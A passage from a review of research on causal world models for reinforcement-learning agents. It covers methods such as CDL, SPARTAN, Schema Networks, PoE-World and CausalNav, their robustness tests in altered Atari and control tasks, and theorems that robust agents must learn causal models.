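where sⱼ′ is the next value. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is zero if variable i adds nothing to what the others already reveal. If it exceeds a small threshold, CDL draws an arrow from i to j.

A separate network for every pair of variables would be expensive, so CDL trains one network per variable and hides different inputs from it. For each variable j, training maximises the sum

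log p(sⱼ′ | a, s) + log p(sⱼ′ | a, s without sᵢ) + log p(sⱼ′ | causes found so far),

with i chosen at random each time. The first two terms provide the comparison for the test. The third trains the finished model, which sees only the causes of each variable. An exploring agent can also earn a reward wherever the full prediction is better than the one based on the causes found so far, since this suggests a missing arrow.

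In simulated chemistry tasks, CDL classified at least 99.1% of the possible arrows correctly. In a task with a robot arm and a table of blocks and markers, it classified 90.2% correctly, which left about 54 of the 552 possible arrows wrong.

Wang and colleagues prove that their test finds genuine causes under certain assumptions, including that the model observes every relevant variable and that no variables duplicate each other's information. Shortcuts tend to arise where the second assumption fails. In the game with the lever, the lamp and the gate, suppose the lever stays down for as long as the lamp is lit. A model can then predict the gate from either the lever or the lamp alone. Leaving out one of them doesn't make the prediction worse, so CDL would find no cause for the gate's movement.

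Lei and colleagues put a price on connections in their world model, SPARTAN. It represents each object separately and uses a transformer to pass information between them, with a switch on every connection. Training minimises

prediction error + λ · (number of open paths between objects),

where λ is the price of a path. The count includes indirect paths through several layers of the network, which would otherwise let information get around a closed switch. The switches can change at every step, so two billiard balls are connected when they are about to collide but not when they are far apart.

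If the penalty on connections is too high, the model closes all of them. Lei and colleagues therefore use the error of a fully connected model as a target and minimise the number of paths needed to reach it. The penalty automatically stays low while the error is above the target, so that the model becomes accurate first, and rises once the error reaches the target.

The table compares SPARTAN with an ordinary transformer and with a model that uses one fixed graph for the whole game. The test environment is Interventional Pong, a version of Pong made for research on causal models. The graph error is the average number of differences between the learned graph and the true one.

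| Model | Prediction error | Graph error |
|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 8.60 | 1.51 |
| Ordinary transformer | 8.83 | 6.37 |
| One fixed graph | 11.36 | 5.42 |

SPARTAN correctly found that the ball drives the paddles. The ordinary transformer predicted the game almost as well but had about four times as many errors in its graph, including an arrow from the score to the ball. This is direct evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning the right causes.

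However, SPARTAN's training data came from ordinary Pong and six altered versions, including one in which the left paddle moves away from the ball. That version breaks the usual correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's, so the data already contained the kind of experiment that ordinary recordings lack. Lei and colleagues labelled each recording with its version, but not with the object the change affected. They also supplied the outlines of the objects, and they offer no proof that the method will find the correct graph.

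A preference for few connections can even favour a wrong rule. COMET's rule for the opponent's paddle uses only the ball's speed, whereas the real rule uses the heights of both the ball and the paddle. If the two rules predict the recordings about equally well, a method that prefers fewer connections will favour the wrong one.

Researchers can expose such mistakes by intervening in the simulator and comparing the result with the model's prediction. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing one property of an object, such as its position or speed, and simulating the next step again. The model must then pick the true result from a set of candidates. In a simulation of three bodies attracting one another, adding a causal component to one world model raised its success rate from 11% to 41%. The component used the simulator's true state during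 training. The study tested only predictions and did not include an agent choosing actions.

### Practising against a frozen paddle

If a world model correctly represents that the ball drives the opponent's paddle, it can generate experience that ordinary Pong never provides. In the earlier worked example, the paddle reading had an error variance of 4 and the ball reading had one of 16, so the agent gave the paddle a weight of 0.8 and missed by 64 pixels once the paddle froze.

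Now suppose that the policy trains in imagination, and that a program freezes the opponent's paddle at a random height in 10% of the imagined play. In that part, the squared distance between the paddle and the ball's arrival height h averages 3,000. (Two unrelated random heights on a field 134 pixels tall would give about this value.) The paddle's overall error variance becomes

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 303.6,

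or about 304. The ball's remains 16, so the best weight for the paddle is

(1/304) / (1/304 + 1/16) ≈ 0.05.

With the paddle frozen at 120 and the ball arriving at 40, the agent now aims at

0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 120 = 44.

It is off by 4 pixels and returns the ball, since it can afford an error of 8. Smaller shares of frozen play help less:

| Share of imagined play with a frozen paddle | Paddle's error variance | Paddle's weight | Miss in pixels |
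|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.80 | 64 |
| 1% | 34 | 0.32 | 26 |
| 5% | 154 | 0.09 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 304 | 0.05 | 4 |

This makes the agent worse at ordinary Pong, where the opponent's paddle is the better cue. With a weight of 0.05 on the paddle, it misses about one ordinary shot in 28, whereas with the original weights it missed fewer than one in 100,000. A clearer reading of the ball would reduce these misses.

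The calculation assumes that the model correctly predicts what the ball does when the paddle freezes. If the model's arrow pointed from paddle to ball, the imagined ball would arrive near the frozen paddle. Following the paddle would then succeed in imagination, and the extra training would reinforce the shortcut.

It also assumes that someone has chosen to freeze the paddle. A program could freeze each object in turn, but some of these interventions would spoil the task. If the ball were frozen, for example, the agent would have nothing to return.

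Finally, the example gives the policy a single pair of weights for all situations, but a neural network could learn to follow the opponent's paddle when it moves and the ball when it doesn't. Such a policy might do well in both ordinary Pong and LazyEnemy but still fail against an opponent that moves the wrong way.

The benefit might also come mostly from the interventions rather than the causal graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) trained 1,240 models on recordings of agents working together, with varying amounts of random action mixed in. Models with more accurate graphs made better predictions, but only because more random action improved both. Among models trained with the same amount of random action, graph quality and prediction accuracy were no longer linked, and models without a graph did as well as models with one. The graph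 did help when the model received only part of the state or had to predict in an unfamiliar layout, but a wrong graph was worse than no graph.

For Pong, this suggests that freezing the paddle in a tenth of real games might work as well as freezing it in games the causal model generates. The model would be most useful where nobody can edit the real game.

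## How agents with causal models fare when the environment changes

The agent that practises against a frozen paddle in imagination is hypothetical. COMET and most other methods for learning causal links only recover the links or predict the next state, and STICA, the agent with causality scores, was tested only on the tasks it had trained on. A few studies have tested agents with an explicit model of causes or rules in a changed environment. These agents often did better than the agents they were compared with, but most also had predefined objects, a planner and assumptions written by people, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage came from knowing what causes what.

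### Schema Networks in altered Breakout

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained an agent on Breakout, where the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The agent learns rules called schemas. Each schema predicts one property of an object at the next step, or a reward, from the current properties of that object and its neighbours, and sometimes from the agent's action. All properties are yes-or-no variables. A schema is active when all its conditions hold, and the predictions combine as

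property at next step = schema 1 OR schema 2 OR … OR no change,

where "no change" keeps an object in its place unless a schema moves it.

Because the possible causes of an event stay separate, the agent can reason backwards. It picks the reward it could reach soonest, finds a schema that would produce it, looks for a way to meet that schema's conditions, and continues until it reaches an action it can take now. It then checks whether it can avoid penalties along the way. It has no learned policy, so it works out its actions again in every game.

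To learn the schemas, the algorithm tries to minimise

share of wrong predictions + C · (number of conditions in all schemas),

where C sets how much simplicity counts. An exact search would take too long, so the algorithm adds one schema at a time and accepts only schemas that never make a false prediction on the training data. This requires a game in which the same situation always has the same outcome. Sticky actions would violate that.

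Kansky and colleagues trained the Schema Network on 100,000 frames of a small version of Breakout and tested it without further training on the standard version and several variations. For comparison, they trained A3C, a model-free algorithm that learns from several copies of a game at once, on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout. The table gives average scores.

| Game | A3C with the image | A3C with the image and objects | Schema Network |
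|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear in random places | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The comparison even favours A3C slightly, because its figures average the best two of five training runs and the Schema Network's average all five.

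The Schema Network received the objects ready-made, while the A3C agents in the first column had to find them in the pixels. The other A3C agents received 34 extra image layers, which marked the pixels belonging to bricks, balls, walls and each of 30 parts of the paddle. With these layers, A3C's average rose in two of the games and hardly changed in the other two, so ready-made objects can explain only part of the gap.

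More seriously, Kansky and colleagues don't report A3C's score in standard Breakout, so readers can't tell how much its score fell when the game changed. A3C may have played poorly from the start. It trained on 200,000 frames, a thousandth of a standard Atari training run, and in a separate comparison on the small game it did not learn reliably within 100,000 frames.

The researchers also compared the Schema Network with a progressive network, which freezes the network trained on one game and connects it to a new network that trains on the next game. Both agents had 100,000 frames of Breakout without the middle wall, then 45,000 with it. The progressive network needed much of this extra training to adapt. The Schema Network played well immediately and learned nothing new, because the ball bounced off the new wall just as it had off the old ones.

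In another experiment, six colours of brick earned a point and two cost a point. During training, about a third of the bricks were bad, and they were placed at random. In the test, good bricks filled one half of the wall and bad bricks the other. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points, against 1.6 for A3C with objects and −3.8 without, although scores varied widely. Here both kinds of agent had trained on the same game until they stopped improving, so a lack of training is less likely to explain the gap. But an agent that returned the ball without aiming would gain about a third of a point per brick in training and only break even in the test. A3C's low scores may therefore reflect poor aim as much as errors in telling good bricks from bad.

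All these variations rearranged the game without changing its laws of motion. LazyEnemy is a different kind of test because it changes how the opponent behaves. A Schema Network might still pass it, because Kansky and colleagues restricted the learning algorithm so that a schema can refer only to objects within a fixed distance. For most of the ball's flight, the opponent's paddle is too far away to appear in the rules for the ball. The same restriction would stop the agent from learning why the opponent moves, since the opponent reacts to a distant ball.

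### Rules written by a language model

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used a language model, GPT-4o, to write the rules. It receives short stretches of recorded play as text, suggests reasons for what changed, and turns each reason into a small Python program. One such reason is that a player touching a ladder moves up by 4 pixels per step. Each program predicts one property of one type of object, and treats all values as equally likely when its condition doesn't hold. The world model multiplies the programs' predictions,

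p(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ · p₂^θ₂ · … ,

and the algorithm chooses the weights θ that best fit the recordings. It deletes programs with weights below 0.01.

In an invented example, one program gives a 90% chance that an object moves left and 10% that it moves right, while another gives 20% and 80%. If their weights are 1 and 0.5, left scores 0.9 × √0.2 ≈ 0.40 and right scores 0.1 × √0.8 ≈ 0.09. Normalizing these scores gives left a probability of about 82%. Lowering a bad program's weight can therefore reduce its influence without rewriting the others.

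PoE-World had a good deal of help from the researchers, who supplied a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each game, a function that checks whether two objects touch, and a planner that searches for ways to make the player touch a goal such as a key. The object lists came from OCAtari, which the researchers had to repair by hand for both games.

The altered version of Pong layers three games on top of one another, so one paddle faces three balls and three opponents. In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer has to get past skulls to collect a key, and the altered version stacks three copies of the lower part of the first room. There were no demonstrations of the altered games.

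| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |

These tests were not strictly zero-shot. PoE-World could train for up to 3,000 steps before the evaluation. The PPO agents trained for 20 million steps on the original games, then on the altered ones for the number of steps in the table.

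PoE-World loses both versions of Pong. By HackAtari's measure of performance change, it lost 24% of its advantage over random play in the altered game, while PPO trained for 20 million steps lost 43%. But PPO started with a much larger advantage, and it still scored 15 points higher than PoE-World in the altered game. The altered game is also harder, because the agent has to return three balls instead of one. Each opponent still follows its own ball, so the change doesn't remove the well-known Pong cue, the opponent's position.

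The result in Montezuma's Revenge is more impressive because no other agent ever reached the key, but it was less reliable than the two scores of 100 suggest. Single planning attempts succeeded five times out of nine in the original room and four out of nine in the altered one. Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran the planner three times on each model and counted the repetition as training.

WorldCoder is a useful comparison because it also uses a language model to write Python code, and here it had the same object descriptions and planner as PoE-World. It produces a single program, which came to fewer than 100 lines for Montezuma's Revenge, against more than 4,000 for PoE-World. In WorldCoder's model, the player could fly around the room and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. The planner never found the key using this model, so planning alone was not enough. Both models consist of explicit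 rules, so the experiment compares many small rules with a single program and does not show how a predictor with no causal structure would have done with the same planner.

The imaginary bullets suggest that prior knowledge from text about other games may also have contributed. A guess based on one game can be wrong in another, but this knowledge can also help. GPT-4o may have learned in training that ladders are for climbing, before it was given any recording. Replacing the names of the objects with meaningless labels would show how much this knowledge contributed.

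Piriyakulkij and colleagues removed from their model the hard constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet don't line up with the top of a conveyor belt. Without the constraints, only two of nine attempts succeeded in the original game, and only two of nine in the altered one. The share of next states that the model predicted correctly barely changed, going from 31% to 30% in the original game and staying at 43% in the altered one. Nine attempts per version are too few to establish the size of the effect. If the effect is real, it agrees with what Maes and colleagues found in Push-T, where average prediction error poorly predicted whether a plan would work.

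### AXIOM and the recoloured objects

*AXIOM* (2025) presents an agent that finds objects in pixels, though only in ten purpose-built games with plain, single-coloured shapes. The agent groups pixels into objects by colour and position, sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, and describes their motion as a collection of straight-line movements. An object's next movement depends on its state, the agent's action and the nearest other object. To choose an action, the agent simulates several sequences of actions and prefers those it expects to bring reward or new information.

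The researchers changed the colour or shape of every object at step 5,000 of 10,000, while the agent kept learning. In the game Explode, new shapes did not hurt performance. When the colours changed, performance dropped slightly, then recovered. AXIOM had treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they moved. This resembles the failure of the Amidar agents when pigs replaced the warriors.

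AXIOM avoided this loss when the researchers set it in advance to identify objects by shape alone. That fix relied on a person knowing which information mattered, as did deleting the opponent from a SCoBot's input. The test also didn't change how the objects behaved, so it can't show whether AXIOM would detect that a familiar object had started to follow a different rule.

The other experiments concern learning speed in unchanged games. Over 10,000 steps, AXIOM collected more reward than DreamerV3 and BBF, a fast-learning model-free agent, in six of the ten games. It matched the better of them in two games and did worse than both in the other two. AXIOM regularly merges similar rules into more general ones. Without this step, its total reward fell from 206 to 48 in Hunt but rose from −68 to −34 in Cross. No comparable experiment shows whether merging helps when the objects change.

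### CausalNav's planner could not change the action

In *CausalNav*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested directly whether a better causal model leads to better decisions. They used two standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and in Pendulum it swings a pendulum up by applying one of five torques. They trained every agent on the ordinary task, then changed the physics and tested it without further training. In CartPole they made the pole 1.5 times as long and as heavy. In Pendulum they multiplied the mass by 1.5 and the length by 1.25.

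CausalNav's model predicts each variable i, such as the pole's angle, from all the current variables x and the action a:

x̂ᵢ = dᵢxᵢ + Σ Aᵢⱼxⱼ + Σ Bᵢⱼₖxⱼxₖ + Uᵢ(a) + bᵢ.

The weight Aᵢⱼ describes the effect of variable j on variable i, and Bᵢⱼₖ describes the joint effect of two variables. U is the effect of the action, d is how much the variable persists by itself, and b is a constant. Training penalises large values of A and B, and the weights that remain serve as the arrows of a causal graph. Every agent in the study learned from the simulator's true state, so the model didn't have to discover its variables.

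For each possible first action, the planner simulates three simple patterns of behaviour over eight steps and measures how close each comes to a target, such as an upright pole. It then adds its advice to the policy's preferences:

final preference = policy's preference + g · ρ · k · advice.

Here ρ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how accurate the model's predictions have been so far, while k shrinks when the policy is already confident. The factor g is 1 if the planner and the policy favour the same action and 0 otherwise.

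Because of the factor g, the planner could not change any of the agent's moves in the test, where the agent always takes the action with the highest preference. Suppose the policy gives left a preference of 1.0 and right 0.6. If the planner also favours left, its advice increases the preference for left, and if it favours right, its advice disappears, so the agent goes left either way.

The researchers compared ten methods on two tasks, using ten random seeds they had not used in development, for a total of 200 training runs. The other nine methods had the same training algorithm as CausalNav and the same budget of 4,096 steps, but differed in the module for reasoning about the state. SOMBRL, the strongest of the nine, uses an ensemble of networks and favours options for which the networks' outputs differ. The table gives average returns.

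| Method | CartPole | CartPole, changed | Pendulum | Pendulum, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalNav | 372 | 367 | −1,202 | −1,219 |
| SOMBRL | 384 | 355 | −1,287 | −1,224 |
| Other eight methods | 264 to 307 | 253 to 303 | −1,354 to −1,273 | −1,302 to −1,228 |

CausalNav had the best average rank, 1.25 out of ten, but its causal planner can't explain that result. In CartPole, CausalNav averages three copies of SOMBRL's module, and in Pendulum it runs an ordinary controller with the causal part switched off. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. The CartPole differences between CausalNav and SOMBRL are also well within the range expected by chance, at −12 points in the ordinary task (95% confidence interval −102 to 78) and +12 points in the changed task (−77 to 101).

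The changes in physics were also too mild to show which kind of model protects against them. No method lost more than 8% of its score in CartPole, and nine of the ten scored better in the changed Pendulum than in the original.

The study's best-known conclusion is that the quality of a causal model doesn't predict its usefulness. In CartPole, the learned graphs had an average F1 score of 0.59 out of 1, clearly better than chance. Zhang and colleagues measured the model's benefit as CausalNav's return minus SOMBRL's for each seed. This benefit had no relation to the graph's accuracy (the correlation was −0.15 in the ordinary task and −0.18 in the changed one). It did correlate with prediction error, at 0.71, but the seeds with the worst predictions showed the largest gains.

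But neither correlation could have shown a real benefit, given how g works. The return depended on the ensemble, while the graph and the prediction error described a component that did not affect the action. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the second correlation a confound. A fair test would let the planner override the policy and then measure whether better graphs lead to better play.

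The closest thing to such a test is a development-phase trial in which a stronger planner did affect the results in Pendulum, lowering returns by 54 points in the ordinary task and 34 points in the changed one. The planner's three patterns of behaviour are poorly suited to a pendulum, which has to build up energy through well-timed swings, so the lower returns may be due to the search as much as the model.

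Zhang and colleagues also say their reliability check withheld the planner on all ten Pendulum seeds because of prediction error alone. But they trained no causal model on Pendulum, and in the reported runs a fixed rule disabled the causal part in any task with more than two actions. They chose that rule after seeing both tasks. Refusing to act on an unreliable model is sensible, but these ten runs don't test it.

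### Taking the causal part out

Ding and colleagues tested their causal component only on prediction, in 32 comparisons covering eight types of world model in four simulated settings. Success after an intervention rose in 21 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in ten. One of the largest improvements was from 11% to 41%.

Ding and colleagues also tested their method without its causal component, which most studies in this area don't do. They train the world model, then the causal component, and then retrain the part of the world model that predicts the next state. For one type of model, in the simulation of three bodies attracting one another, the original version picked the right outcome 11.5% of the time and the full method 31%. Without the causal component, the figure was still 27.7%, so about five sixths of the gain came from something else, perhaps the extra training. This estimate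 is uncertain because the figure for the same combination of model and component is 15% in the main results.

The word "causal" doesn't always refer to cause and effect. *CSWAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a "causal semantic" model for robots that learn by imitation. Here, "causal" means that the network uses past and present frames but never future ones. The model contains no graph of which variables affect which others.

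Their experiment is still useful because it separates two ingredients. They trained robots in simulation on 50 tasks in tidy scenes, then tested them without retraining in scenes whose appearance was randomised. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts in the randomised scenes.

| Model | Without robot pretraining | With robot pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, the existing model | 1.8 | 10.2 |
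| CSWAM, with the added module | 9.4 | 45.2 |

The pretraining started from 5,000 hours of robot data. Pretraining alone added 8 percentage points, the new module alone added about 8, and the two together added 43. The module contains a video network already trained on other footage, so part of its contribution may also come from broader training data. Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage on real robots, where average success under changed conditions rose from 27.5% to 70%.

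### What each success depended on

The table sets the studies side by side. Scores before and after the change are comparable only within a row.

| Study and system | Supplied in advance | What changed | Training after the change | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansky and colleagues: Schema Network | Labelled parts of objects; causes must be nearby | Layout of Breakout | None | 36 → 21 to 41 in games with bricks |
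| Piriyakulkij and colleagues: PoE-World | Objects, a contact check, a demonstration, goals | Number of balls in Pong; room in Montezuma's Revenge | Up to 3,000 steps | Pong −12 → −14; Montezuma 100 → 100 |
| *AXIOM* | Straight-line motion; influence of the nearest object | Colour or shape of objects | Continuous | Slight drop with new colours, then recovery |
| Zhang and colleagues: CausalNav | Simulator's state; target state | Length and mass of the pole or pendulum | None | CartPole 372 → 367; Pendulum −1,202 → −1,219 |
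| Ding and colleagues: causal component | Simulator's state during training | One property of one object | None | Prediction only |
| Liu and colleagues: CSWAM | Pretrained video network; demonstrations | Appearance of the scene | None | 84% → 45% |

Planning at test time probably explains much of the Schema Network's and PoE-World's success in changed environments. When a wall appears in the middle of the screen, an agent with a fixed policy repeats its old shots, while a planner can look for a way around. But the planner needs a model that is still correct after the change. WorldCoder used PoE-World's planner and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, and the planning agents that Maes and colleagues tested in Push-T failed when only the background changed colour.

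Ready-made objects also helped, but they can't fully explain the results. A3C remained far behind in Breakout even when it received them, and PPO agents with exact coordinates lost every point on LazyEnemy. The PPO agents that coped with LazyEnemy had object masks but no causal model.

The studies may understate the importance of assumptions about which objects can affect each other. The Schema Network considers only neighbouring objects, AXIOM only the nearest one, and PoE-World has a built-in test for contact. In games about collisions, these assumptions are nearly always true, and they rule out many spurious links before learning begins. But designers supply these assumptions, which would mislead an agent in a game where distant objects influence each other, as the ball influences the opponent in Pong.

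None of these studies isolates how much causal structure contributes to an agent's decisions. Ding and colleagues remove the causal component but test only prediction, and Zhang and colleagues compare agents whose causal planner has no influence. LazyEnemy is a revealing test because it breaks a link that a misleading cue relied on during training, and none of the changed games in these studies did that.

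A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether a causal graph helps. Two world models would learn from the same recordings of Pong, with the same list of objects, and feed the same planner. One would be an ordinary network that can use every object to predict every other, and the other would also have to learn a causal graph. If the planner chased the wrong ball position on LazyEnemy with the ordinary network but not with the graph, the graph would be the only available explanation for the difference. The recordings would have to include some variation in how the opponent moves, or the second model might learn the wrong graph. With that variation, the ordinary network might also do well without a graph.

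## What has been proved about causal models and robustness

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes. This is true whatever the agent's architecture or training. The proof does not show that adding a causal model to an agent makes it robust, and it covers a simpler kind of task than an Atari game.

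### Decisions, shifts and regret

Richens and Everitt describe a task with a causal influence diagram. This is a causal graph with a node for the agent's decision, a node for the utility (the score the agent tries to maximise), and nodes for the chance variables that make up the environment. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes. In the earlier worked example, where an agent has to estimate the height at which the ball will arrive, the diagram is

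arrival height → reading of the ball → aim

arrival height → opponent's paddle → aim

arrival height → utility ← aim.

The changes in the theorems are called shifts, and they consist of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables:

do(V = f(V)).

Holding the opponent's paddle at 120 and moving it 10 pixels above where it would have been are both local interventions. A mixture is a random choice among several local interventions, with fixed probabilities. For example, adding random noise to a variable is a mixture of many small displacements. LazyEnemy is not strictly local, because it depends on the ball's direction and the paddle's previous height.

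The agent's regret δ after the shift is the average utility of the best possible policy minus the average utility of the agent's own policy.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 is about perfect agents, which follow the optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions. In almost all environments, these policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility, directly or indirectly. The exceptions depend on finely tuned coincidences, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

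Theorem 2 allows for mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, its policies determine a model whose probabilities P′ are close to the true ones:

|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ).

The bound γ is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows.

Theorem 3 proves the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best policy for any known shift, including interventions that depend on other variables, such as LazyEnemy. Earlier work had already proved this for exact models. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small amount ε, the regret of the resulting policies grows linearly with ε.

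The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition behind the first two theorems. To keep utility high despite disturbances, an agent has to take into account how the direct causes of utility affect utility, what affects those causes, and so on back through the graph.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

The proof of Theorem 1 involves finding the points where the agent's best decision switches. A game with a lamp and a gate illustrates this, using probabilities from an example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.

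The agent has to guess whether the gate is open or closed and earns 1 point if it is right. It sees neither the lamp nor the gate, but it always makes the best guess for whatever intervention is in force. The gate is closed 70% of the time when the lamp is off and 10% of the time when the lamp is on. A researcher who doesn't know these figures can recover them from the guesses alone:

1. The researcher switches the lamp off. The agent guesses "closed".
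2. The researcher now uses a mixture. With probability q the lamp is off and the gate behaves as usual, and otherwise the researcher forces the gate open. The gate is therefore closed with probability 0.7q.
3. The researcher lowers q from 1. "Closed" stops being the best guess when 0.7q falls below 0.5, so the agent switches to "open" at q = 5/7. The researcher sees the switch and calculates P(closed | do(lamp off)) = 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 0.7.
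4. The researcher repeats this with the lamp on, when the agent guesses "open", and mixes in a gate that is forced closed. The switch comes at q = 5/9, so P(open | do(lamp on)) = 0.5 ÷ 5/9 = 0.9, and the gate is closed 10% of the time.

The two results differ, so the lamp affects the gate. In the earlier game, a lever drove both the lamp and the gate, so the results would have been the same with the lamp on or off, however closely the lamp and the gate were correlated in ordinary play.

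The example also shows why small regret leads to small errors. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch early or late, anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the researcher's estimate of the 70% chance could be anything from 67% to 74%. With a regret of up to 0.1, the range is 64% to 78%, so the largest error roughly doubles. If the lamp changed the gate's chances by only two percentage points, the researcher could miss the effect with either agent.

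Richens and Everitt tested their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They recovered causal structure from the agent's decisions alone and measured how the errors depended on its regret.

### What the theorems assume

Theorems 1 and 2 assume that the agent's decision does not affect the utility by changing the environment. Guessing the state of a gate and classifying an image both meet this condition, because the agent's answer doesn't change the gate or the image. The theorems therefore exclude Pong, where the agent's moves change where the ball goes, and other ordinary games. Richens and Everitt adopted the restriction mainly to simplify the proofs, and expected that later work could remove it.

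The best policy also has to depend on the environment. If an agent could see exactly where the ball will arrive, moving there would be best under every shift, so we could not infer from its success what drives the opponent's paddle. The earlier worked example, with its imperfect readings, meets this condition because the best weights for the ball and the paddle are 0.2 and 0.8 while the opponent follows the ball, but 1 and 0 when its paddle is frozen.

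In addition, the agent knows which shift has occurred. Its policy has the form

π(decision | observations, shift),

so it can switch to the ball as soon as it learns that the paddle is frozen. Without that information, an agent with the same perfect causal model would keep the old weights and miss.

This assumption doesn't weaken Theorems 1 and 2. An agent that performs well without information about the shift could also perform well if given that information, by ignoring it, so the theorems apply to it as well. But the assumption limits Theorem 3, which guarantees good policies only for known shifts. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a zero-shot test on LazyEnemy, where the agent isn't given the information that the opponent has changed.

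Theorems 1 and 2 apply only to agents that make good decisions under all mixtures of local interventions on all the variables in the environment. These mixtures can produce any probability distribution over the variables, so HackAtari's 224 variations are very few by comparison. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model. The theorems don't cover some changes, such as adding new variables or changing what earns reward.

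The theorems also limit what training can achieve, because an agent can't reliably learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. For example, recordings of the heights of the ball and the paddle don't show which drives the other, so a training method that uses only these recordings and makes no further assumptions can't guarantee robustness to every shift. Data from the altered environment can help even without rewards, because if intervening on one variable changes how another behaves, the first must influence the second.

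### When the agent's actions change the game

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that robust agents must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the environment. This removed the most restrictive assumption for games, that an agent's actions don't affect its environment. In an example from their earlier workshop paper, an agent controls a lawn sprinkler and knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. It gets a reward if the grass is wet and a penalty for using the sprinkler. Its decision affects the reward directly, through the penalty, and indirectly, through the grass.

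The workshop paper gives an algorithm, LearnCID, that recovers the causal model from the agent's policies using switch points like those in the lamp and gate game. It can also handle games that unfold over time, by representing two consecutive time steps in one diagram and treating the earlier action as a chance variable. If the rules don't change, the arrows between these two steps are the same throughout the game.

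But this version of the result needs several things that an Atari researcher wouldn't have:

- The agent must make the optimal decision under every mixture of local interventions. Ceriscioli and Mohan left agents that are only nearly optimal to later work.
- The researcher must already know all the variables, the utility function, and what the agent's action affects directly within the same time step.
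- The reward must depend directly on the action, as it does with the cost of using the sprinkler. Points in Pong depend on where the ball goes, so the game would need something like a small charge for moving the paddle.

LearnCID isn't a practical way to study Atari agents either. In the worst case, its running time grows with bⁿ, where n is the number of variables and b is the largest number of values any of them can take. If each of the console's 128 bytes of memory counted as a variable with 256 possible values, bⁿ would be about 10³⁰⁸.

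### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent may have to deal with new goals instead of a new environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The agent's policy then determines the probability P of every transition from one state to the next, with an error of at most

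√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 if the agent can handle goals with 51 sub-goals, and at most 0.033 if it can handle 501. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9), the error is at most 0.032 if it can handle 5,001 sub-goals. Agents that often fail therefore still need an accurate model to handle long goals.

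The proof again relies on the agent's choices. For example, a researcher could offer an agent two goals and have it commit to one with its first action. The first goal is met if at least r of its next 100 pulls of a lever open a gate, and the second if fewer than r do. The value of r at which the agent switches from the first goal to the second shows roughly how often the lever works.

Short-sighted agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action, are exempt. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, so it makes the same choice whether two actions have a 60% and a 50% chance of success or a 99% and a 1% chance. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect short-sighted policy need not reveal anything about the size of the transition probabilities.

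They also tested the result in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's condition, but did well on average. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and the average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem covers only environments the agent can fully observe.

The world model in this theorem is predictive but not necessarily causal. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose X affects Y within a single time step. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next may be just as compatible with Y affecting X, and an agent can use them to plan for any goal without knowing which variable affects the other. It needs that knowledge only if someone intervenes on X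 or Y. The ability to pursue many goals in ordinary Pong would therefore not guarantee success on LazyEnemy.

### When nobody announces the change

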